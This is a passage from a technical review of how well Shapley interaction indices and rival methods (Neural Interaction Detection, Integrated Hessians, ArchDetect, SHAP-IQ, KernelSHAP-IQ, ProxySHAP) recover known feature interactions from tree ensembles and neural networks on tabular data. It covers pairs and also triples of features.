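A near-copy of a feature can hide it altogether. When Oh made x₂ almost identical to x₁, the models relied mainly on one of the two, and in XGBoost x₂ had no relevant effect in 72% of rows. If a model uses the near-copy instead of the original feature, the indices will attribute any interaction the original has in the real process to the copy.

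### Interactions that trees miss

Tree depth caps the order of the interactions that a model can contain, so a setting that many users choose for speed or accuracy also limits what an index can find. In a simulation by Friedman and Popescu, the true function had a strong three-way interaction and a pairwise one among 100 features. The model's error in estimating that function was 0.43 with two-leaf trees, which allow no interactions, and 0.18 with trees that had four leaves on average.

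Trees can also miss interactions they are deep enough to represent. Training is greedy, so each step picks the split that most reduces the error immediately. Suppose the outcome is x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 equally often (XOR on a different scale). Splitting first on either feature leaves an average outcome of zero in both branches, so neither split appears useful. A split on one feature becomes useful only after the tree has split on the other. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) attributes the difficulty to this lack of any single-feature effect that could guide the search.

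*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that, for XOR, the expected error of greedy trees and their ensembles stays above a fixed bound unless the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of features.

With few features, a tree can easily split on one of the interacting features by chance. Suppose a path has six splits, and the first five fall on different features at random. The chance that those five include x₁ or x₂, so that the sixth split can use the other, is 89% with eight features but 5% with 200. This is only a rough guide, since an ensemble has many paths and chance patterns in the data also affect the splits. But it fits Oh's XOR scenario, where XGBoost had eight features and both indices ranked the true pair first on average. That result doesn't carry over to a genetic table with thousands of columns.

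### Telling substitution from gating

Oh was mainly interested in how features interact. The earlier OR and AND have the same negative value, but the OR is a case of substitution, while in the AND an unmet condition switches a feature off, which Oh calls gating. To tell such cases apart, Oh compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in the row's actual context, and measures what the remaining features do without it. If the context weakens the feature's effect, Oh labels the feature redundant when the remaining features make up for at least half of the loss, and gated when they don't. Other labels cover features whose effect the context strengthens, reverses or leaves unchanged.

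Oh then tested whether Shapley values could produce the same labels on functions where the right label is known. Overall accuracy is for XGBoost, and the other columns pool all the models that each method could explain:

| Information used | Overall | Gated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII: the feature's own value and the pair's value | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII: also the total attribution of all other features | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
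| k-SII: also the sign of the known partner's value | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| TreeSHAP: also the total attribution of all other features | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Oh's own method | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The zeros slightly exaggerate the failure. A rule that always answered "redundant" would get every redundant case right, so Oh must have counted undecided answers as wrong. The conclusion still holds, because the two values alone do not distinguish the cases. Adding the attribution of the remaining features raised k-SII's overall accuracy to between 0.88 and 0.91 across the three models. A full order-2 explanation already includes the values needed, so adding them requires no further model runs. TreeSHAP did worse mainly because it identified only 40% of the cases in which the context reverses a feature's effect.

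The labels are also more reliable when small effects are ignored. With a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations, labels from the trained models matched those from the true functions in 95% of cases. With a threshold of 0.01, the match for XGBoost fell to 70%. Small interactions in a trained model are often absent from the true function, so their labels are unreliable.

In random forests on four real datasets, Oh found that 45% to 57% of pairs of features with nearly the same SHAP value had different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, for example, the other features in the row strengthened the effect of smoking for obese smokers and weakened it for other smokers. The correct labels for these datasets aren't known, so the results show that the labels add detail, but not that the detail is accurate.

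*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) points out that SHAP values also don't show whether an interaction requires a feature to be high or low. Its simulations therefore count a TreeSHAP interaction as correct if it has the right features, while the paper's own method must also get the directions right.

### How far the results reach

Interactions in Oh's functions are easy to detect. In the pair scenario, the interaction's typical size is 35% of the output's standard deviation, and the noise is about 4%, compared with 50% in Friedman and Popescu's simulation. Gao and Sun found that 40 of the 104 true pairs in the ten functions from Tsang and colleagues had strengths below 2% of the function's standard deviation. False pairs in Oh's XGBoost models reached 3% to 4% in individual rows, so interactions that weak would often be hard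 to distinguish from false pairs.

Oh, working alone, tested a method Oh had developed, and Gao and Sun likewise tested their own method, LENS. This is less worrying than usual in Oh's case because Oh reports that the new method, with a precision@k of 0.91 on XGBoost, was slightly worse than the established indices at finding pairs. The two studies agree on the main points, that SII ranks strong pairs well in boosted trees and that H² often doesn't.

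A more decisive test would take correlated features from real tables and generate only the outcomes from known functions, with noise as strong as in real data. The functions would include some with weak interactions, XORs with no single-feature effects, and additive functions, for which any reported interacting pair is a false positive. Researchers would tune XGBoost in the usual way, train it at several depths, and compute each index under both marginal and path-dependent removal, so that a difference between two indices can't come from the removal rule.

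Researchers could also check the index and the model separately, even without access to the true function. XGBoost lets users specify which features may interact, an option Herbinger and colleagues used in another experiment. If the settings prevent two features from sharing a path, the model can't learn an interaction between them, so any non-zero value for that pair is an error of the index or its removal rule. Pairs that the settings allow but the true function doesn't contain would show how many false interactions come from training.

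## How well the indices recover known interactions from neural networks

For boosted trees, software can compute the pairwise SII without sampling coalitions, so a wrong ranking comes from the removal rule or the trained model. For neural networks, it can also come from estimation error. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) points out that computing the SII exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as the number of features grows. Analysts therefore usually estimate the index for a network from a sample of coalitions, and a poor estimate can be mistaken for a flaw in the index.

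Exact values can still be computed when a table has few features. Oh computed them by running each model on all 2⁸ = 256 coalitions of eight features. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that they can also be computed for some models with a special structure, such as those built by multiplying small arrays together. For these models, the sum over all coalitions of the other n − 2 features becomes a polynomial of degree at most n − 2, which n − 1 evaluations determine.

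For ordinary networks, the simplest estimator averages discrete derivatives over random orderings of the features. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a weighted regression instead, but *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* notes that it scales badly because the number of interaction terms grows quickly.

### Rivals that use weights, derivatives or two coalitions

Networks also offer information that trees don't, and two rival methods use it. Neural Interaction Detection, from Tsang and colleagues, needs only the trained weights. Features can interact only if they meet at a common hidden unit, so the method scores a pair by

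strength(i, j) = Σ z_s · min(|w_si|, |w_sj|)

where the sum runs over the units s in the first hidden layer and w_si is the weight from feature i to unit s. The factor z_s measures the unit's influence on the output. To get it, multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and add up the paths. Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum because it worked best among six kinds of average.

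Neural Interaction Detection uses the absolute values of a network's weights, so it misses cancellation between hidden units. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. It has no interaction and the marginal SII is zero, but Neural Interaction Detection gives the pair a strength of 2.

Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, uses the fact that many networks are smooth. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which explains a prediction by adding up the network's gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the row x. Applying that method to its own output gives, for two different features,

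Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) · ∫∫ αβ · f_ij(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

where f_ij is the derivative of the output with respect to both features and both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the network doesn't couple the features, f_ij is zero everywhere and so is the score. Together with the main effects, the scores sum to f(x) − f(b).

Γ is scaled differently from the SII. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Γ(1, 2) and Γ(2, 1) are both 1/4, and each feature's main effect is also 1/4. The SHAP interaction values would be 1/2 in each off-diagonal cell and zero on the diagonal.

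ReLU networks need an extra step because they are piecewise linear, and the second derivatives of each piece are zero. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus, without retraining, so the scores describe a slightly different function from the one in use. For neural networks, Diamond uses Expected Hessian, the version that averages over many baselines.

Archipelago, the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, works with any model. Its detection step, ArchDetect, computes the discrete derivative of a pair next to just two coalitions, the one with all other features and the empty one:

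score(i, j) = ½ · [Δ(i, j; all others)² + Δ(i, j; none)²]

After scoring pairs of features, ArchDetect merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. With 40 features, it checks two coalitions of the other features per pair instead of about 275 billion. It can therefore miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features have the row's values and the rest have baseline values. Suppose a function returns 1 only when features 1, 2 and 3 have the row's values and feature 4 has its baseline value. ArchDetect gives the pair {1, 2} a score of zero, while the pair's SII is 1/6.

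### The early comparisons

Tsang and colleagues tested their method, Neural Interaction Detection, on ten functions of ten features that later became a standard benchmark. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Their method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the tree-based test Additive Groves and 0.76 for Friedman and Popescu's statistic, but they didn't test a Shapley index.

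Their results show how networks learn the wrong interactions. On one function, a plain network scored only 0.85 because it represented single-feature effects through shared hidden units. Adding a small separate network for each feature raised the score to 0.996. On another function, the same addition lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.70 because the separate networks approximated the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) with one parabola per feature. In both cases, an exact SII would have measured the interactions the network learned, including the wrong ones.

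Janizek and colleagues did include the SII. They trained networks on five independent features until the networks explained over 99% of the variance, then compared each method's scores with the known interactions. With five features, they could compute the SII exactly. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Products, averaged over rows | Products, single rows | Max and min, averaged over rows | Max and min, single rows |
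|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Second derivative at the row | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |

The averages use absolute values, which avoids the cancellation that probably affected Aghilar and colleagues' XOR experiments. But all ten pairs interact in both functions, so the perfect scores show only that the SII ranks real interactions by strength, not that it can distinguish them from pairs that don't interact.

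The low scores in the last column may be due to the choice of reference value rather than the methods. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the term max(x₁, x₂) equals 3, but with a baseline of zero its discrete derivative is 3 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the derivative subtracts the single-feature effects. If the reference was the value of the whole term, even an index that computed the interaction exactly from the true function would score badly.

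In a larger test with ten features, 20 of the 45 pairs interacted. Janizek and colleagues scrambled the interactions in the outcome one at a time, starting with the one each method ranked highest, and retrained the network after each step. A good ranking makes the error rise quickly. Integrated Hessians outperformed every other method in the main text, but a sampled SII did equally well in the appendix. The advantage of Integrated Hessians was speed. With 500 features, estimating the SII of every pair in 1,000 rows would have taken about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples.

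Janizek and colleagues also made one check against laboratory data, using a network they trained on 12,362 measurements of how patients' cancer cells responded to pairs of drugs. For venetoclax and artemisinin, Integrated Hessians gave higher interaction values in samples where separate single-drug measurements showed synergy. The network was not trained on those measurements, so it had learned something real about this pair, but a result for one pair is little evidence about the others.

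### A failure that came from sampling

The worst published result for the Shapley indices comes from the Archipelago paper. It used four functions of 40 features, with a row of ones and a baseline of minus ones. The AND terms equal 1 when all their conditions hold and −1 otherwise. The scores are AUCs:

| Method | Products of pairs | Two 20-way ANDs | Two 20-way ANDs, one requiring baseline values | A mixed three-way AND and a 20-way AND |
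|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper says the other methods were not designed for these interactions, and its functions were chosen to suit ArchDetect's two coalitions. But these failures don't follow from the definitions of the Shapley indices. A 20-way AND that rises from −1 to 1 has a Möbius coefficient of 2, so every pair inside it has an SII of 2/(20 − 2 + 1), or about 0.105, and a Shapley–Taylor value of 2/190, or about 0.011. Uncoupled pairs get exactly zero. Ranking pairs by the size of their exact values would therefore give both indices an AUC of 1 on all four functions.

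The scores of 0.50 must therefore come from the estimates. A pair's discrete derivative is non-zero only in coalitions that contain the other 18 features of the AND. A sampler that includes each feature with probability 1/2 would draw such a coalition once in 262,144 samples, while one that follows the SII's weights would do so about once in 19. The function in the last column has 193 true pairs, three of them in the three-way AND. An estimate that detects those three and returns zero for every other pair has an AUC of 0.508, which fits the 0.51 in that column.

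These functions were also written by hand, so the Shapley scores don't show how well the indices recover interactions from trained networks. Neural Interaction Detection did need a trained network, but it probably scored low for a different reason. If each feature is 1 in half of the rows, a 20-way AND holds in about one row in a million, so the training data would contain hardly any examples of it.

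Later tests fit the sampling explanation. When computed from all coalitions, k-SII ranked pairs about as well on Oh's neural networks as on the tree models. In Gao and Sun's benchmark, sampled indices did worse than TreeSHAP. Archipelago has become a standard baseline for other kinds of data, such as images in *H-Sets* (2026) and text in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024).

### Equally accurate networks with different interactions

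Even a perfect estimate describes only one network, and another network might predict just as well with different interactions. In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much interactions can vary across a Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type whose error is at most ε above that of a reference model.

For each model, Li and colleagues replace features with unrelated values and record how much the error rises. The interaction score of a pair is the rise when both features are replaced, minus the two separate rises. This is the discrete derivative of predictive power next to all other features, with the sign reversed. It isn't a Shapley index, because it uses only one coalition. The range for a pair runs from the lowest to the highest score in the set:

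[min score(i, j; f), max score(i, j; f)] over all models f in the set

They applied this to a network that predicts reoffending from six features of 7,214 defendants in Florida, with ε = 0.05. For age and prior offenses, the range depended heavily on how they generated the other models:

| Source of the alternative models | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search that rescales the network's inputs | −0.00122 | 0.00198 |
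| Small deliberate changes to the weights | −0.00017 | 0.00014 |
| Retraining from different random seeds | −0.000010 | 0.000012 |

The greedy search produced a range about 145 times as wide as retraining did. It is the least realistic of the three methods, because it takes a trained network and distorts its inputs until the error reaches the limit. Still, the range included zero for all 15 pairs under all three methods, so these data don't show whether any of the interactions is positive or negative.

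Li and colleagues also trained a network on the last of the four Archipelago functions. They describe its predictions as accurate, but its interactions matched the true ones with an AUC of only 0.56. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the right interactions. The same is true of simpler models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that some GAMs rely on interactions while others predict equally well from main effects alone.

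### Graphs learned inside the network

Some neural networks for tabular data represent each feature as a node in a graph and learn the strength of every connection. In transformers, attention weights play a similar role by controlling how much each feature's representation draws on the others. Reading interactions from these connection strengths or attention weights would take much less computation than calculating an index.

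*The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the graphs that neural networks learn match the true interactions between features. The researchers generated ten-column tables from known graphs, using either normal distributions or nonlinear causal models, and trained four networks on them (FiGNN, T2G-Former, INCE and FT-Transformer). The learned connections matched the true graph with an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, and training on up to 100,000 rows didn't help. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find graphs, scored close to 1 on the normally distributed data.

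This is a test of learned graphs, not of Shapley indices, and it uses a different meaning of interaction. A connection in the true graph means that two columns remain dependent once all the others are known. In normally distributed data, the expected value of one column given the others is a weighted sum of them, so there is no non-additive interaction to find, whatever the graph looks like. An SII with marginal removal should therefore give every pair zero on the true function, which is correct but would fail this test.

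The study does rule out using attention weights in place of an interaction index, because the weights missed the dependence between columns. The wrong graphs also made predictions from small samples worse, since every network except FiGNN improved when Dubbeldam and colleagues allowed only the true connections.

### Pretrained networks

Few researchers have tested the interactions in pretrained networks such as TabPFN-3. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) come closest in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. One of their simulated outcomes is a sum of products, so no feature predicts the outcome alone. They compared TabPFN-3 and another pretrained network, TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees on datasets with 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 features.

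The experiments measured the importance of single features, not of pairs. When each model was retrained without one feature at a time, the features that mattered most matched the true ones with an average F1 score of 0.79 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. With SAGE, which computes Shapley values for predictive power, most models scored 0.92 to 0.96, although only on tables with ten features. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a method can find interacting pairs. For example, with four independent features, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ contain different pairs but give every feature the same importance.

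The prediction errors are more informative here, because a model can predict a sum of products only by learning interactions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report the avoidable error as a share of the outcome's variance. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 0.8. The pretrained networks averaged 0.22 and 0.27, and the boosted trees 0.40 to 0.55. The networks therefore learned much more of the interactions than the trees did, but still failed to capture about a quarter to a third of the variance that the products create.

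*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used pretrained networks to choose interactions for a GAM. On regression tasks, when the GAM included four or five interactions, those chosen by SII had an average rank of about 4.9 on prediction error (lower is better), compared with 3.4 to 3.9 for Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor. With two interactions, SII did slightly better than both. The true interactions in these tasks are unknown, so the ranks show which pairs help prediction, not whether the pairs really interact.

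### Separating the index from the network

In small tables with strong interactions, nearly all the error in ranking pairs comes from the network, since Oh's k-SII made no ranking errors on the true functions, although its values had a correlation of only 0.982 with the correct ones.

In wide tables, the early failures of SII and Shapley–Taylor came from sampling. No study has measured how much error comes from the index, the training and the sampling on the same networks. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish error in the model from error in the estimate, but they report only their total.

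An experiment with 12 features could separate them, since 12 features have only 4,096 coalitions. Researchers would generate outcomes from known functions, including additive ones, and train several equally accurate networks on each. They would then compute the SII in three ways, with the same rows and the same background data:

- exactly, on the true function
- exactly, on each trained network
- by sampling, on each trained network

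Comparing the first two would separate the index's errors from the network's, as in Oh's benchmark, and comparing the last two would measure sampling error. Differences between the networks would show how much the data determine the interactions.

For wider tables, researchers could set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. A single unit computing ReLU(x₁ + … + x_m − m + 1) is the AND of m binary features. Its SII can be calculated exactly from a formula even when the table has 400 features, so any error in a sampled value must come from the sampling.

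## Whether interactions among three or more features can be detected

The benchmarks for trees and networks scored pairs, even when the true function was a product of three features. In Oh's three-way scenario, 10x₁x₂x₃, an index succeeded if it ranked the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} highest. Chen and colleagues likewise broke each larger interaction into pairs. This is legitimate because every pair within an interaction also interacts. But the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ has the same three interacting pairs and no three-way interaction, so a perfect score on Oh's function doesn't show that the index detected the three-way interaction.

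In Oh's function, most of the output doesn't even depend on the three-way term. If the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, marginal removal splits the variance of 10x₁x₂x₃ as follows:

| Terms | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Three single features | 73.0% |
| Three pairs | 24.3% |
| The triple | 2.7% |

An index could get the triple completely wrong and still describe this function well.

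### The size of the search

The number of candidates grows quickly with the order:

| | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates among 30 features | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 |
| Candidates among 100 features | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |
| Payoffs in each discrete derivative | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If 1% of false candidates pass a threshold, a table with 100 features produces about 50 false pairs but more than 1,600 false triples.

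The individual values also get noisier. If each payoff has an independent error of the same size, the error of the discrete derivative grows with the square root of the number of payoffs, so it is 41% larger for a triple than for a pair. Higher-order effects are often smaller as well. In Oh's function, the typical size of the three-way term is 58% that of a pairwise term, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 2.4 from pairs to triples.

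Computing exact interaction values for a general model requires evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions of its n features, which is over a billion for 30 features. Tree ensembles are an exception, since TreeSHAP-IQ computes their values without sampling. For other models, researchers have developed three main ways to estimate higher-order values from a limited number of coalitions.

### SHAP-IQ: one payoff for every group

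The older approach orders the features at random and updates a group's SII only if the group's members are adjacent in the ordering. With 30 features, each ordering therefore updates 1 in 15 pairs, 1 in 145 triples and 1 in 1,015 groups of four.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, avoid this waste by rewriting the index as a weighted sum of payoffs instead of discrete derivatives:

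SII(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S ∩ T|) · w(|T| − |S ∩ T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all coalitions T, S ∩ T contains the members of S that are in T, and w(t) is SII's usual weight for a coalition of t other features. Every payoff now appears in the formula for every group, with only its sign and weight changing. The estimator works in three steps:

1. Evaluate all the very small and very large coalitions, for as many sizes as the budget allows.
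2. Draw coalitions of the remaining sizes at random.
3. For each group, multiply each sampled payoff by the group's weight, divide by the probability of drawing that coalition, and average. Add the exact part from step 1.

The estimates are right on average and converge to the exact index as the sample grows. Their weakness is that each term contains a whole payoff rather than a difference between payoffs. If a model's outputs are around 100 and the three-way effect is 1, the estimator has to recover the 1 by canceling numbers near 100. Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the problem by first subtracting v(none) from every payoff, but this removes only the baseline they share.

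### KernelSHAP-IQ: one order at a time

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, fit the values by regression, starting with the lowest order:

1. Sample coalitions once and evaluate them.
2. Fit the Shapley values of the single features by weighted regression, as Kernel SHAP does.
3. Subtract the fitted part from each payoff and fit the pairwise SII to what remains.
4. Subtract the pairwise part and fit the triples to the new remainder. Continue up to the chosen order.

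The regression coefficients come from the Bernoulli numbers. A pair contributes −1/2 times its SII to a coalition that contains exactly one of its members, and nothing to any other coalition. A triple contributes +1/6 times its SII to a coalition that contains exactly one of its members, −1/6 times its SII to a coalition that contains exactly two, and nothing to any other coalition.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the correct SII for single features and pairs. For triples and larger groups, its correctness is a conjecture that they checked numerically, and the procedure needs an extra correction for very small and very large coalitions. They also warn that errors at lower orders carry over, because the triples are fitted to the residuals from earlier steps.

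The number of values to estimate also limits the method. With 30 features, step 4 has to estimate 4,060 values, and a regression needs at least that many coalitions to determine them all. With 100 features, it would need at least 161,700.

### ProxySHAP: a tree model of the payoffs

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* presents ProxySHAP, which trains XGBoost to predict the payoff of sampled coalitions. Each row of the training table is one coalition, and each column is 1 if a feature is known and 0 if it is missing. ProxySHAP then calculates the interactions of this tree model, the proxy, exactly, so it doesn't have to estimate thousands of separate unknowns. As in TreeSHAP-IQ, groups whose features never share a path get zero without any calculation.

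The proxy isn't perfect, so its interactions differ from those of the original model. Because the index of a sum is the sum of the indices, ProxySHAP can correct the difference separately:

index of the model = index of the proxy + index of (model − proxy)

It estimates the last term with the same weighted sum that SHAP-IQ uses. If the proxy is good, the remaining payoffs are small, which eases the cancellation problem.

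The tree proxy works better for triples than one might expect, given that greedy trees struggle with XORs in ordinary data. In the table of coalitions, the payoff of a three-way XOR changes only when all three features are known, so the proxy has to learn an AND rather than an XOR. A coalition that contains one of the three features is more likely to contain the other two than a coalition that doesn't, which gives the tree a useful first split.

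The correction is less dependable at higher orders. The paper proves that if every coalition size is equally likely in the sample, the variance of the weighted sum for a group of k ≥ 2 features is at most proportional to

n^(k − 1) / m

where m is the number of evaluated coalitions. For 30 features and 10,000 coalitions, this is 0.003 for pairs, 0.09 for triples and 2.7 for groups of four. Leaving aside the constant factors, the typical error would be about 5%, 30% and 160% of the largest payoff. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction usually improved pairwise values when the budget was large enough, but it made the values of triples worse in games with more than 30 features, even with large budgets. Without the correction, the estimates keep the proxy's errors however many coalitions the analyst evaluates.

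The depth of the proxy's trees also limits which interactions the uncorrected method can detect. For wide tables, the paper recommends 2,000 trees with a depth of 3. No path in such a tree can test four features, so the method returns zero for every group of four.

### How close the estimates come

Published comparisons cover third-order values for many kinds of models. *SHAP-IQ* tested interactions up to order 4 on a language model and an image classifier, each with 14 features, using up to 16,384 evaluations, which equals the number of possible coalitions. The SHAP-IQ method was more accurate than sampling random orderings for SII and Shapley–Taylor, but a regression was more accurate for third-order Faith-Shap on the language model. KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate method for triples on the same kind of language model. Neither paper used tabular models in its main third-order tests.

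The broader benchmark in *shapiq* compares estimators at orders 1, 2 and 3 on 100 games, each of which combines a task with a dataset and a model. Regression methods were best at explaining single predictions. Methods that group coalitions by size were best for other tasks, such as measuring how much each part of a training set contributes. Regression methods also became less accurate when higher-order interactions dominated a game.

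ProxySHAP's tests covered 54 datasets, many of them tabular, with 30 explained rows per dataset. Its tree version had the lowest error for third-order SII at almost every budget, though a linear proxy did better in a few cases. ProxySHAP also kept its lead on tabular datasets with up to 25 features, where the explained model was TabPFN, so its advantage there did not come from using boosted trees to approximate another boosted ensemble.

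Being the best estimator doesn't mean being accurate, and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* gives some sobering absolute figures. They come from a neural network trained on a small diabetes dataset with ten features, with the results averaged over 89 rows. TN-SHAP is the paper's own method, which fits a multiplicative approximation of the network around each row. The table shows the cosine similarity between estimated and exact values, where 1 means that the two sets of values are proportional and 0 means that they are unrelated:

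| Order | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 evaluations | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

At order 3, the estimates were almost unrelated to the exact values, and the standard deviations across rows were larger than the averages.

Sampling error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so 1,000 evaluations could have covered nearly all of them, and KernelSHAP-IQ should then have been close to exact. Its order-1 values also got slightly worse when the budget rose from 100 to 1,000. The estimates and the exact values may have used slightly different payoffs, perhaps because they replaced missing features differently. Such a mismatch would hardly affect order-1 values but could severely distort order-3 values. The paper proves that if payoffs are off by at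 most ε, a value of order k can be off by up to 2^k·ε, and the true third-order values of a smooth network may be very small.

A second experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. An approximation that captured 80% of the variance of a known function reproduced its first-order values with an R² of 0.96, but its third-order values with an R² of only 0.74. When it captured 98%, the R² was at least 0.99 at every order. An approximation that looks accurate enough for single features may therefore not be accurate enough for interactions among three.

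These comparisons all measure how close an estimate is to the exact index of a given model or game. They don't test whether the triples with the highest values interact in the process that generated the data. A perfect estimator would still report any false triple the model had learned. Boosted trees probably learn many, since a single path that tests six different features creates an interaction term for each of the 20 triples among them, and later trees would have to cancel any that are false.

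### Checking one triple is easier than finding it

The variance bound above applies when one sample of coalitions is used to estimate interactions for every group. If the analyst is interested in one particular triple, the sample can favor the coalitions that matter for it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves that the variance is then at most 4^k/m times the square of the largest payoff, regardless of how many features the table has. With 10,000 evaluations, the typical error for a triple is at most 8% of the largest payoff.

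So an analyst could first screen the pairs and then check only the triples whose pairs stand out. If the screen reduces 100 features to ten, 120 triples remain to be checked instead of 161,700. The choice of index affects which triples survive. For a three-way XOR, screening by the pairs' Möbius coefficients would discard the triple, while screening by pairwise SII would keep all three pairs. SII spreads higher-order effects over pairs, which helps here even though it makes order-2 explanations misleading.

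The screen can still miss a triple, because a pair's own coefficient can cancel its share of the triple's coefficient in some rows. Averaging absolute values over rows makes complete cancellation unlikely. The check also has to include interactions above order 3. In the four-feature AND from the fraud example, every triple had an SII of 1/2 although the function has no three-way term.

### Two tests that went beyond pairs

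Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, propose a method that finds interacting triples of features from pairwise measurements alone. It adds features to a model in random order and records how much each addition lowers the prediction error. For each pair, it plots the two features' contributions against each other, separating the trials by which feature was added first. The L-score summarizes the shape of the two clouds of points. It is −1 if a feature helps only once the other is present, 0 if the order makes no difference, and +1 if only the feature added first helps.

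Shamail and McWhite argue that SHAP interaction values detect synergy but miss redundancy. In their example, the outcome equals X₁ and a second feature equals X₁³ plus noise. The L-score was strongly positive, while the SHAP interaction value showed no interaction. But the outcome depends on X₁ alone, so zero is the correct value for a measure of whether the function combines the two features. The redundancy is in the data, and the L-score detects it because it measures predictive power. An SII computed with predictive power as the payoff would detect it too, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit example.

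For the product X₁X₂X₃, all three pairs had L-scores of about −0.7, and a three-dimensional plot showed that the error fell only when the last of the three features was added. The plot identifies a triple, but someone has to choose which three features to plot. The pairwise scores are less reliable. Suppose the features are independent and equal to −1 or 1, and the model always predicts as well as its current features allow. For x₁x₂x₃, the formula gives each pair −1. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, it gives each pair 0, the score for independent features, even though no feature predicts anything alone. When x₁ is added before x₂, their contributions are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2), depending on when x₃ is added. These points lie along a diagonal, a pattern that is scored as a sign of independence.

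For the older test, described in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 models as sums of known terms, some of which contained several features. They tested five methods that explain predictions with one number per feature, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the row being explained. To allow for interactions, they added up the numbers for all features in a term, or in several overlapping terms, and compared the total with the true contribution. SHAP did best, but the errors of all five methods grew with the order of the interactions, the number of interactions and the number of features.

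Exact Shapley values with marginal removal would pass this test perfectly, because the Shapley values of the features in a separate term always sum to that term's value minus its average, whatever its order. SHAP's growing error must therefore come from how the software estimated the values, probably from too few coalitions, rather than from Shapley values themselves. On three real tabular datasets, where the models were GAMs and small additive networks, SHAP's totals were nearly perfect, with a cosine distance of at most 0.003. Carmichael and Scheirer's results show that estimation gets harder as the order rises, but they didn't test an interaction index, so their results don't show whether one can detect an interaction among three features.

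Aghilar and colleagues included a synergistic triple in their eight-feature dataset, but they scored only single features and pairs. None of these experiments tested whether a Shapley index could pick the true triple out of all the candidates in a fitted tabular model.

### How high an order tabular data need

Enouen and Liu's tests only partly support the idea that interactions among three or more features rarely matter in tabular data. The GAMs that matched neural networks in those tests used groups of up to three features for bike rentals and up to five for forest cover. Bordt and von Luxburg's random forest relied on interactions of much higher order.

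The *shapiq* benchmark measures how well explanations of different orders reproduce the payoffs of all coalitions. For a prediction of Californian house prices, Shapley values alone had a weighted R² of 0.36. Adding pairwise interactions improved the fit considerably, as it did in the other applications. When a game consisted of one large interaction, Shapley values had an R² of 0.11 for an interaction of four features and −0.57 for one of eight, which is worse than always predicting the average payoff. These games needed a higher-order explanation for a good fit.

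Pairwise interactions may well be enough for most predictions, but a good pairwise fit doesn't show that three-way interactions are absent. In Oh's function, the best model without the three-way interaction leaves only 2.7% of the variance unexplained, a gap that realistic noise would hide. If the same three features ranged from −1 to 1 instead, the three-way interaction would account for all of the variance. How much a model loses without three-way interactions therefore depends on the features' averages as well as on how the process combines the features.

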